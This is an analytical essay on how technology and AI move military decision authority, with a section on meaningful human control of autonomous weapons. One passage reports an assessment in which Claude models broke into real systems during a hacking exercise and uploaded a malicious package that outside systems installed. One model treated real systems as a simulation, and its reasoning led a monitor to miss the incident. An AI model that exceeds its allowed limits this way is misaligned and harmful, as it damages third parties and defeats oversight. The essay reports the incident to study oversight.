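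Doctrine matters because it gives subordinates something to follow when their orders don't cover a situation. Builder and colleagues found that neither Guderian at Sedan nor Harold Moore, an American battalion commander at Ia Drang in Vietnam in 1965, had clearly expressed his concept of the battle, and that both relied on doctrine and training instead. Their command systems were otherwise adequate but could not replace the strategic decisions that someone still had to make and communicate. A commander's concept also has to be sound. Bernard Montgomery explained his plan for Market Garden, the Allied airborne attack in the Netherlands in 1944, but it was unsound and did not account for correct intelligence.

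Personality is the hardest factor to put into numbers. The model assumes that a general's only goal is to reduce the loss, so it cannot explain why McChrystal and the general with the Predator used similar technology so differently.

### Van Creveld's rule

Van Creveld's *Command in war* describes the history of command as an endless search for certainty, in which each new technology brought new limitations along with new possibilities. In his view, no technology removes uncertainty, and successful armies organized themselves to act despite it.

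*Coping with the Bounds* quotes van Creveld's reasoning that an army lacking the information for a task has three options. It can build a larger headquarters with more channels, simplify its organization drastically so that it needs less information, or divide the task among units that can each handle a part semi-independently. He thinks the first two are inadequate and may be self-defeating, and considers the third superior "in virtually every case". He expects headquarters to stay involved with these units, which need self-contained resources, regular reports in both directions and informal contacts. Headquarters must also actively search for information beyond what reaches it routinely.

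The cases strongly support the claim that uncertainty persists despite new technology. The Aegis system on the *Vincennes* had the airliner's correct altitude, but the crew still believed the plane was descending. Franks could see his own units on a screen but not the fighters attacking them. *Crack in the Foundation*, by the American lieutenant colonel McMaster (April 2003), calls the belief that information technology would lift the fog of war unfounded. Marcone's battle at the Euphrates bridge that month supports this view.

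Technology can move authority up to a commander long before it removes his uncertainty. In the model, the general should take the decision back as soon as he knows which half of the range is right, even if he is still unsure of the exact distance.

The record on dividing the task is more mixed, and "virtually every case" is too strong. Moltke in 1866, Guderian in 1940 and McChrystal in Iraq all gained from letting subordinates act on their own judgment. Dowding did too, but he also built the kind of central information system that van Creveld distrusts, and his controllers could not have met the raids without it. Allied codebreakers and the staff who routed convoys around U-boats also helped from the centre, doing work that no convoy captain could have done alone. Steinmetz's independence lost Prussia men and opportunities in 1870, and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003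 was cut off from other units.

His requirement that headquarters search for information itself is more convincing, because a general who relies only on his subordinates' reports learns only what they choose to tell him. Such searches can still go wrong, as Hentsch's mission to the Marne did. Builder and colleagues argue that, at a minimum, a commander must hear the information that refutes his plan. The analyst's note about the school was information of this kind, but it never reached the targeting staff before the Minab strike.

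*Coping with the Bounds* extends van Creveld's rule to business, but includes a case that counts against a simple version of it. In 1994 a small American design company appeared on the cover of *Fortune* for letting its employees take charge. The owners had given them authority without much accountability, and there were no formal performance reviews. Eight of the ten young graduates in the photograph left within a year.

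### How much eight cases can prove

The most useful comparisons are cases where the technology stayed nearly the same while authority moved. Lincoln changed how he used the telegraph between 1862 and 1864. Hitler took over decisions from an army that already had good long-distance links in 1940. Truman reserved the atomic bomb for himself within days of its first use. These cases show that authority can move without a change in communications. Communications still mattered, because Truman could not have kept such control over bombers he could not reach.

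Eight cases are also too few to show how much each cause matters. Even if each of five possible causes (information, delay, trust, stakes and enemy interference) were simply high or low, they could combine in 32 ways, and the cases cover only some of these. Several causes also changed together when Hitler centralized authority, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The cases are not independent either. Moltke studied the war of 1859, American officers later copied German mission command, and the engineers who built Patriot borrowed from Safeguard. Armies that made similar choices may have been imitating one another rather than separately discovering what works.

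The evidence suggests that a communication link lets a superior decide, but whether he should depends on what he learns independently, how long he must wait, how much he trusts the subordinate, and how much harm a mistake would do. An army could test parts of this in exercises. It could give live video to a randomly chosen half of its headquarters, then record how often each headquarters overruled the officers below it and whether the decisions improved. These exercises would not fully reproduce the pressure of combat, because the officers would know that no lives were at stake.

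## Will AI centralize or decentralize command?

Drone video could inform a general and, if he shared it, his captains. AI can do the same, and it can also take over part of the decision. Some writers expect AI to concentrate authority in one headquarters, while others expect it to spread authority to small units. A third group thinks human judgment will become more valuable at every level.

### One headquarters that can digest everything

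A superior who cannot read every report has to leave some decisions to other people. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, argue that AI will weaken this limit. They use US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop", which divides a decision into four steps: observe, orient (make sense of the observations), decide and act. They expect machines to speed up every step except deciding, which will move further up the chain of command. A leader who treats AI as an "all-seeing oracle" may stop consulting an experienced staff. He may also bypass the commanders between himself and the front and direct units himself.

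Practical arguments also support this forecast. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* points out that a central warehouse of servers can run AI models too large for any computer in the field. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, added that missiles and cyber attacks launched from thousands of miles apart can converge on one target only if a higher headquarters coordinates them. Sidharth Kaushal, the analyst who found the case for an "all-empowered theater commander" coherent, said such commanders could be lethal "when everything goes right". But he thinks initiative is more likely to move down the chain of command, because an enemy will attack the communication links that a central headquarters depends on.

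Simonetti and Tripodi's argument from speed is weaker. They suggest that leaders may centralize decisions to cope with a "flash war", in which forces engage each other in fractions of a second. But neither a president nor a lieutenant can approve a shot that quickly. A president can only set the conditions beforehand, as Eisenhower did for nuclear weapons, and let machines apply them. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, also expects war to outpace human thought, but concludes that this will make commander's intent decisive. If both are right about the speed, senior leaders would gain power over the rules, while people at every level would lose control of individual shots.

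Their own examples suggest that commanders will still have a choice about how much to delegate. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the whole chain of command could watch the 1st Marine Division advance, but its superiors chose to leave its commander free to act. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve a target for a single platoon or squad. Both examples involve networks rather than AI.

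### Expert help for small staffs and cut-off units

The political scientist and army reserve officer Benjamin Jensen argues the opposite in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. He says headquarters have grown so large that their staffs are hard to coordinate and their locations are easy for an enemy to find. AI agents could let a much smaller team do the work by drafting plans, comparing options and updating estimates. Kaushal thinks a forward command post could then plan a complex operation without a large staff.

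Suppose a battalion loses contact with its brigade and has to find another way across a river. It may have no bridging expert and only one logistics officer. An AI model on the battalion's computer could estimate which bridges will carry its vehicles and whether it has enough fuel for the detour. That removes one old objection to delegation, that headquarters has experts and the battalion does not. The battalion still wouldn't know whether the neighbouring unit was heading for the same bridge.

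Jensen's team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested several designs for an AI-assisted staff in three scenarios: a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a missile campaign and an invasion. The best design in all three had people and AI agents continually revising the plan together and giving the commander a set of options. The test compared ways of organizing a staff, so it cannot show whether junior commanders would gain authority. With a small, efficient staff, a general who likes to micromanage could do more of it.

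Staffs also show little sign of shrinking yet. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that the Pentagon's AI service, GenAI.mil, gained 1.5 million users in six months. Yet Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes that if a revolution in white-collar work is brewing, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon". Both may be right, since officers can use AI to write memos without the Pentagon cutting their posts. Field headquarters have a stronger reason to shrink than offices in Washington, because smaller headquarters are easier to hide from missiles.

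In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026) advises the US Air Force rather than making a forecast about AI. He wants commanders to share information across the whole force but leave decisions with subordinates unless the risk is too great. They would list the exceptions in advance, such as attacks that might widen a war or use up very scarce weapons. Anyone who wanted to keep another decision at the top would have to justify it.

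Galey also warns that complicated plans centralize authority, because when 40 units depend on one another's exact timing, a small change by one of them threatens the rest. AI makes such plans much easier to write. A planning agent could therefore make a small staff less dependent on headquarters, but also give it a plan that no subordinate dares to change.

Supporters of decentralization also disagree about what a junior officer should see. Matei and Reed want AI to send frontline units only what they need, and cite research in which extra information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse. Galey, like McChrystal, wants subordinates to share their superiors' picture of the battle. Overload is a problem, but a subordinate cannot question information that a filter has removed. Admiral Pound's signals to convoy PQ 17, for example, were short and clear but left out his doubts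 about where *Tirpitz* was.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made the best-known case for the third position in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They describe AI as a technology for prediction, which means using available data to fill in missing information. When prediction gets easier, good data and judgment become more valuable because prediction depends on them. By judgment, they mean deciding what matters and how much.

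For example, suppose software estimates an 80 per cent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 20 per cent chance that it is a bus. That estimate doesn't settle whether to fire, because somebody still has to decide how bad each mistake would be. If hitting a bus would be twice as bad as letting a launcher escape, an officer should fire whenever the chance of a launcher is above 67 per cent, so he should fire here. If it would be ten times as bad, he should wait until the chance is above 91 per cent.

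Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies can safely automate tasks where the data are good and people agree on what they want, as in some logistics and maintenance. Strategy and command usually meet neither condition, and an enemy also has a strong incentive to corrupt the data.

They explain why people will still be needed but not which people. Judgment is centralized if a ministry decides once, for every drone, how bad it would be to hit a bus, and stays local if each captain decides before an attack. Prediction and judgment may also become harder to separate, because an AI model given a general's past orders can predict what he would choose. He might then approve its predictions without thinking the question through again.

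*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* builds on a similar argument by the scholar James Johnson. It treats centralization and decentralization as two ends of a range and argues that an army should move along that range during an operation. Headquarters might control the opening of a campaign closely, leave more to its units as the fighting develops, and take back control for a coordinated attack. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to test as a forecast because almost any outcome would fit it.

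### Two exercises with an AI planner

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two American exercises from July 2025. The players used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

On 18 July, students on a staff course at the US Army War College played a wargame set in the Pacific. Because of earlier trials, the organizers at first discouraged the AI-assisted team from using the AI tool Donovan. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits, which the players noticed only after half an hour. Even then, one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team had anchored on the first answer, which delayed the correction and nearly made the team lose the game.

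In the other exercise, on 1 July, trainee army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The lead facilitator then remarked that the students had left out Taiwan. Donovan's output had not mentioned it either, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot infer possibilities that nothing in its data suggests.

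That conclusion goes too far. The students missed Taiwan as well, so the exercise does not show a difference between people and machines. GPT-4o is also a poor guide to later models. Nichols cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which the best models of 2023 had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert four minutes. By August 2026, that task length had passed 16 hours.

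The evidence about deference is more useful but mixed. One player deferred to Donovan in the Pacific game, while the strategists settled on a much milder policy than Donovan had recommended. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and do not count how often players accepted or rejected Donovan's advice. They also did not test whether AI moves decisions between ranks. An exercise could test this by giving the same software to headquarters in some games and to subordinate units in others. Observers would record who first proposed each decision, who changed it and who could have stopped it.

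Current wars offer some evidence. Maven let senior American officers approve far more strikes than before, which fits the centralizing forecast. In Ukraine, software steers some drones after the pilot loses contact, so authority has moved from a person to a machine at the front. A forecast that covers only shifts up and down the chain of command would leave out the second change.

### Where the comparison with telegraph and radio breaks down

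Washington could use the telegraph and radio to overrule a general, but they only carried decisions that people had made and could not draft a plan. The air defence computers are a closer precedent for AI, because Patriot's software classified aircraft and could fire on its own. But Patriot used fixed rules and sensors that people had chosen, whereas an AI agent can choose its sources, change its priorities and give work to other agents.

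Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the shared map for a group of warships. It requests data from particular ships, aircraft and allies based on where it estimates the map is incomplete. If the admiral asks whether anything is missing, the answer depends on the same software that selected the data. When the watch changes, the new officer receives the agent's earlier inferences mixed with actual sightings. The agent therefore influences the admiral's decisions before he makes them, even though he keeps all his formal powers.

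The Pentagon is building something similar. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

Another difference is that an army can copy an AI model thousands of times. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on shared models lose the variety of thinking that would reveal the models' blind spots. Suppose three staffs each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a feint for a real attack. If their mistakes are independent, a general who follows the majority will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three rely on copies of one model that always err together, he will be wrong 10 per cent of the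 time, and their agreement will make him more confident.

Human staffs can share mistakes too, as the French did about the Ardennes in 1940. Similar thinking also helps when units are out of contact. Moltke spent years teaching his officers to think alike, and copies of an AI model might provide some of that immediately. But if every battalion uses the same model, whoever trains and updates it will influence thousands of decisions that look local. A few engineers could end up with the real authority, even if the army had formally delegated it to its battalions.

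A machine also cannot be punished, which could push authority upwards. The journal article on AI and mission command argues that a court can convict a commander but not a robot, and that citizens are entitled to have someone answer for what the state does. It concedes that people forgive human mistakes more easily than a machine's, even when the machine makes fewer. A general who delegates to a captain knows that the captain can also lose his career over a bad decision. With software, no subordinate shares that risk, so the general may insist on approving its actions himself, even if he has no time to examine them.

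### Can mission command extend to machines?

Nichols, who learned mission command in the US military, thinks it can work with AI agents. Since 2023 he has run dozens of them on computers in his basement to find underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers do. He gives them an intent and lets them work when he is out of reach. He wants the Pentagon to put agents under human commanders, test them on real missions and run them on models that military units control themselves. He accepts that a commander can't hand accountability to an agent, and so must own all the risk.

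He also thinks a commander should learn what each agent can do, as with a new officer, because ability in one task is weak evidence of ability in another. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes an expert 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

The trial in his basement is encouraging but easy. Nobody there is trying to deceive or destroy the agents, and a bad purchase costs only money.

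Wilcox and Metcalf reply that mission command cannot be automated. They argue that a good commander has an emotional bond with the troops and understands their morale in a way that software cannot. They also ask what happens when a subordinate's initiative replaces the original goal, or needs reserves that another unit is counting on. The second objection is stronger, though it applies to people as well. Steinmetz, for example, sent his army across the road Moltke had assigned to another army.

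Richard and colleagues raise a harder problem. An agent may change its priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new orders could look the same either way. The commander can question the agent as he would an officer, but the agent's explanation may not be reliable.

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how obedience can go wrong. In four incidents, testers gave its Claude models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

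Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it had done. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that its surroundings were real. The other models showed less restraint. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. These two models pursued the objective and disregarded limits that a sensible subordinate would have understood without being told. A commander would find this just as dangerous as the disobedience most people fear from machines, although it is close to the opposite problem.

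Clearer orders would have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. These rates do not carry over to a military headquarters, because the tests involved hacking and lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. An officer who supervised an agent by reading its explanations could make the same mistake.

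Machines do have one advantage as subordinates, which is that testers can replay their decisions. Anthropic could return a model to the same moment, change one piece of evidence and see what it did. Grant had no such way to find out whether Thomas would have attacked in the week before Nashville if there had been no ice. A commander could therefore know an agent's habits better than any officer's, provided that the agent behaves in the field as it did in the test. Richard and colleagues doubt that it will, because an agent that stores memories can change even when its software stays the same. They suggest that approval to use an agent should expire after a set period or under set conditions.

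They also recommend limits that the system enforces while it runs, as a coded lock on a nuclear weapon does, rather than limits that exist only as rules. The testers told the models that they had no internet access when they did, and disconnecting them would have enforced that limit. Armies can probably extend mission command to machines in this narrower form, with a stated purpose, a tested task and limits that the agent cannot cross. They would be unwise to rely on a machine to recognize an unstated limit, as Moltke could rely on his best officers to do.

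### What the new organizations suggest

On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the army or navy. Hegseth wants it running by 1 October 2027, but Congress must first pass legislation. Until then, a small team called Project Agincourt will test its methods.

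The plan centralizes oversight of equipment that the services have mostly bought separately, placing it under one senior officer. Each military department will also create career paths for specialists in autonomy. But Hegseth also promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, so that soldiers and engineers can adapt their machines quickly. These promises concern buying and adapting equipment. The announcement did not settle who may order an autonomous weapon to attack, or how much its software may decide.

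The question of who should control military AI models resembles Stanton and Grant's dispute over who should control the telegraph cipher. Nichols argues that units should control their own models, a position close to Grant's. A unit with its own model could keep using it when communication links fail, and the model's mistakes would not all be repeated across the army. But the unit might skip testing that a central office has the resources to do. Stager had a similar concern about local control, fearing that Grant's staff officers would garble the cipher.

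## What the record implies for meaningful human control

Hegseth's announcement left open how much an autonomous weapon's software may decide. Campaigners, philosophers and many governments would limit this by requiring meaningful human control. The phrase is popular partly because hardly anyone opposes it, but governments that use similar words allow very different things.

### Where the term came from

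Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in April 2013. In a critique of British policy, it called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Richard Moyes, one of its founders, and the political scientist Heather Roff later explained why they included the word "meaningful". They argued that most people would not accept a machine that used force with no human control, but also that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

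The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. For example, a commander may want a drone to destroy armoured vehicles but spare any carrying wounded people. A drone that recognises only the shape of the vehicle fails the condition, because it would also attack the vehicles carrying wounded people.

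The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly blame them for the result. The Patriot officer who unintentionally fired a missile in 2003 by ordering launchers to "ready" did not understand what his order would do. The engineers knew how the software worked, but they had no part in that day's decision.

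Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and a person's approval does not guarantee that either is met. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* turned the firing key himself, but his decision did not respond to the fact that the airliner was climbing. The theory's weakness is that the tracking condition alone does not settle whose reasons should count when people in the chain of command have different ones. For example, a drone may follow a captain's wishes perfectly but not the general's.

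### American, British and NATO wording

The United States avoids the word "control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the UN's expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, and that judgment over force did not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

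Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so in practice the policy is close to the American position. Britain also said for years that it had no plans for fully autonomous weapons, but its definition was so strict that few existing machines would have met it. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition.

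NATO's 2021 AI strategy asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", almost exactly the words of the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. It also says that people must be responsible for AI systems and able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. These principles cover all military uses of AI, including decision-support software, but they don't specify how much a person must know before approving an attack.

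The American directive is the most detailed of the three. It requires testing under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces receive them. But the exemptions are broad, as the text shows when applied to equipment like that in the earlier cases:

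| Equipment | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot steers by cable until impact | Manually guided munition, outside the directive | No |
| Drone that locks on to a vehicle the pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, with a crew supervising, defending a base against missiles | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles it recognises | Autonomous | Yes |
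| Maven | Not a weapon system, outside the directive | No |

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the directive at the centre of Washington's argument over whether there are adequate safeguards for dropping bombs with AI. Yet by its own terms, the directive would not have applied to the software that recommended the school at Minab, and it also leaves out autonomous cyber weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

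### An overdue revision and two more years of talks

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required it to review the text every year afterwards. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one published. Since late 2023, American law has required the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so they may hear of a revision before the public does.

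The memorandum does not say whether the new directive should ask for more human judgment or less. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command, and it holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Its definition of "controllability" is weak, though. A system qualifies if people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action, but with a weapon they might not be able to act until after the explosion.

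The White House also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Congress's December 2024 declaration still covers part of what that guidance covered.

Diplomats have made little more progress. From 16 November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, met in Geneva for its review conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Members decide by consensus,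 so one country can block a text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

Countries that want a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024, 166 states there supported a resolution on autonomous weapons and three opposed it. But a treaty would not bind the main builders of these weapons if they refused to join. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the Geneva agreement a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

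### How well people check machines

All these standards assume that a person who can correct a machine often will. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. The gauges were always right, and the students had been told so. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they took it anyway 65 per cent of the time.

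In a related study, Mosier and colleagues (1998) showed airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator while the engine's other instruments looked normal. Despite their experience, the pilots shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered a confirming sign that had never appeared. The petty officer on the *Vincennes* may have made a similar mistake.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran experiments that more closely resembled warfare. Their 558 participants briefly saw images of people marked as enemies or allies, decided which they had seen, and then heard an AI's opinion before choosing whether to fire a drone's missile. The AI's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the rate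 expected from guessing.

People differ in how readily they defer to AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after offering them advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. An army that gives every officer one short course on AI might therefore produce the most trusting users.

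The experimenters set up conflicts between person and machine, and a careless participant put no lives at risk, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often officers would go wrong. The studies are more useful for comparing remedies. In further experiments in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Training about automation bias reduced the number of bad recommendations people followed, but not the number of events they missed. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as individuals did.

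### Approval without time or independent information

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer described doing with Lavender, has formal authority but very little control. More time would help only if he had other evidence to check. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong because the records are out of date. A reviewer who sees only those records will probably approve all 10, however long he spends. If he also had recent photographs, he might catch eight.

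One objection is that people also reject good recommendations. Suppose the same reviewer wrongly turns down 3 per cent of the 990 sound targets, or about 30. He has then made more mistakes than he has corrected, which would justify removing him if all errors counted equally. But he is worth having as long as hitting a civilian building is at least four times as bad as leaving a valid target alone for the day, and few people would put the ratio that low. The objection is much stronger in missile defence, where wrongly rejecting a target may let a missile hit a barracks.

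The requirement for independent information is also easier to test than a requirement for "meaningful" control. An inspector could plant a few false targets in an exercise and count how many the reviewers caught. If they caught almost none, their approval would not be a safeguard, even if the rules required it.

### Limits that people set in advance

When there is no time to approve each shot, people can still decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits of this kind in 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Eisenhower set similar limits in his instructions to his nuclear commanders.

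Critics rightly answer that nobody can foresee what will happen after the weapon starts, but the risk depends heavily on how narrow the limits are. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any minute that a civilian will enter the area under attack. Over the 11 seconds of a guided drone's final approach, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. Over an hour's search, it is 45 per cent. A landmine is limited in place but not in time, so it may kill a farmer 20 years after soldiers lay it.

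Someone must also be accountable for the limits. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a fully autonomous weapon did, since its makers and commanders could not have predicted it. That is a good argument against vague limits. An officer who lets a drone attack any vehicle on one road for ten minutes has decided much more than one who tells it to find the enemy somewhere in a province, and an investigator can judge that decision. The experiments on accountability also suggest a practical benefit, because people check more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves.

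Governments often fail to hold anyone to account, even when a person plainly made the decision. The United States disciplined nobody over the *Vincennes*. A rule that names a responsible officer will accomplish little if no inquiry follows, or if the Pentagon keeps the findings secret, as it was still doing with the Minab report in mid-October.

### What a weapon does when contact is lost

Someone has to choose in advance whether a weapon that loses its link will abort, return, wait, continue to a target that a person has already chosen, or pick a new one. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 forbade semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from picking a new target if they lost communications. The policy section of the 2023 version is more general. It requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input if it cannot finish an engagement within its limits, and a weapon without a link can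 only stop.

An enemy can exploit any fixed response to lost contact, as a Ukrainian jamming unit did with Russian drones that turned back. If every drone aborted when it lost contact, a cheap jammer could stop every attack. The commander therefore needs to know the response in advance and keep it secret from the enemy. The response can also differ from one mission to another. A drone attacking a warship at sea might reasonably continue, while one flying towards a town should crash in a field.

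On taking office, each British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. In it, the prime minister may order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the decision to the commander. The choice is secret, but each crew can find an instruction in its safe, whereas in 1962 the officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had to argue about what to do.

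### How more oversight can mean less judgment

After an accident, governments tend to require approval from someone more senior. This helps if that person has information or responsibilities that the people below lack. Schlesinger probably saved the *Mayaguez* crew by refusing to attack every boat, and a president should decide whether to risk a war with China.

A senior reviewer can also replace a better judgment with a worse one, as Admiral Pound probably did with convoy PQ 17. Adding reviewers can make everyone involved less careful. An analyst who expects a general to check a target may look at it less closely, while the general assumes the analyst has already checked it thoroughly. The finding that pairs caught no more automation errors than individuals suggests that requiring another person's approval is a poor way to improve judgment.

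Supporters of central review might reply that local officers have their own biases and may want to shoot. One answer is to make attacks easier to stop than to start, by requiring both headquarters and the unit to agree to an attack but letting either call it off. This rule would have slowed McChrystal's raids, but it suits attacks on fixed sites, where a day's delay usually does little harm. In missile defence it would carry the same risk as the US Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot crews.

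The directive's senior review avoids part of this problem because it happens before a weapon reaches the forces, when there is time to examine test results. But three officials in Washington cannot know which road a captain will choose two years later, so their approval can support but not replace the captain's judgment about an attack.

### Meaningful human command

Some writers would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", the phrase that Hepworth and colleagues took as their title. The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt had proposed a version in 2023, modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments she would accept if she later became unable to speak. Devitt suggests that a commander could sign an "advance control directive" before a mission, after careful discussion of what an autonomous system may do and in which circumstances.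 The system could then act too fast for a person to follow, or for more weeks than anyone could keep watching.

This fits how armies already work. A general answers for his orders and for the training of his troops, even though he does not control every rifle. It also puts human judgment at a stage when there is time for it. If a commander spends a day with lawyers and engineers setting the conditions for an interception, then has one second to approve it, the day's work matters much more than the approval.

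The medical comparison also exposes weaknesses in advance directives. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that living wills, a common kind of advance directive, had largely failed because people could not predict what they would want and the document was often missing when doctors needed it. A patient also accepts the risk for herself, while a commander's directive puts it on soldiers and civilians who never agreed to it.

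Command also usually means giving orders to somebody who can understand and refuse them, and soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. A weapon has no such duty. In 2015 Human Rights Watch pointed out that commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but that this rule may not cover a weapon's actions, because a machine cannot commit a crime. The opposite danger is that a person with little real power over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

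Meaningful human command is most convincing as a demand for better preparation. It becomes dangerous if governments can use it to count a signed document as control over a weapon that nobody can predict or stop. Devitt's directive would be useful with the narrow limits and lost-contact instructions described above, but would then differ from meaningful human control mainly in name.

### When the supplier sets limits too

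All these standards assume that authority comes down a chain of command. A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model can also limit what armed forces do with it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

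The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from subcontracting to it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company argued that this made little sense because the Pentagon also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws.

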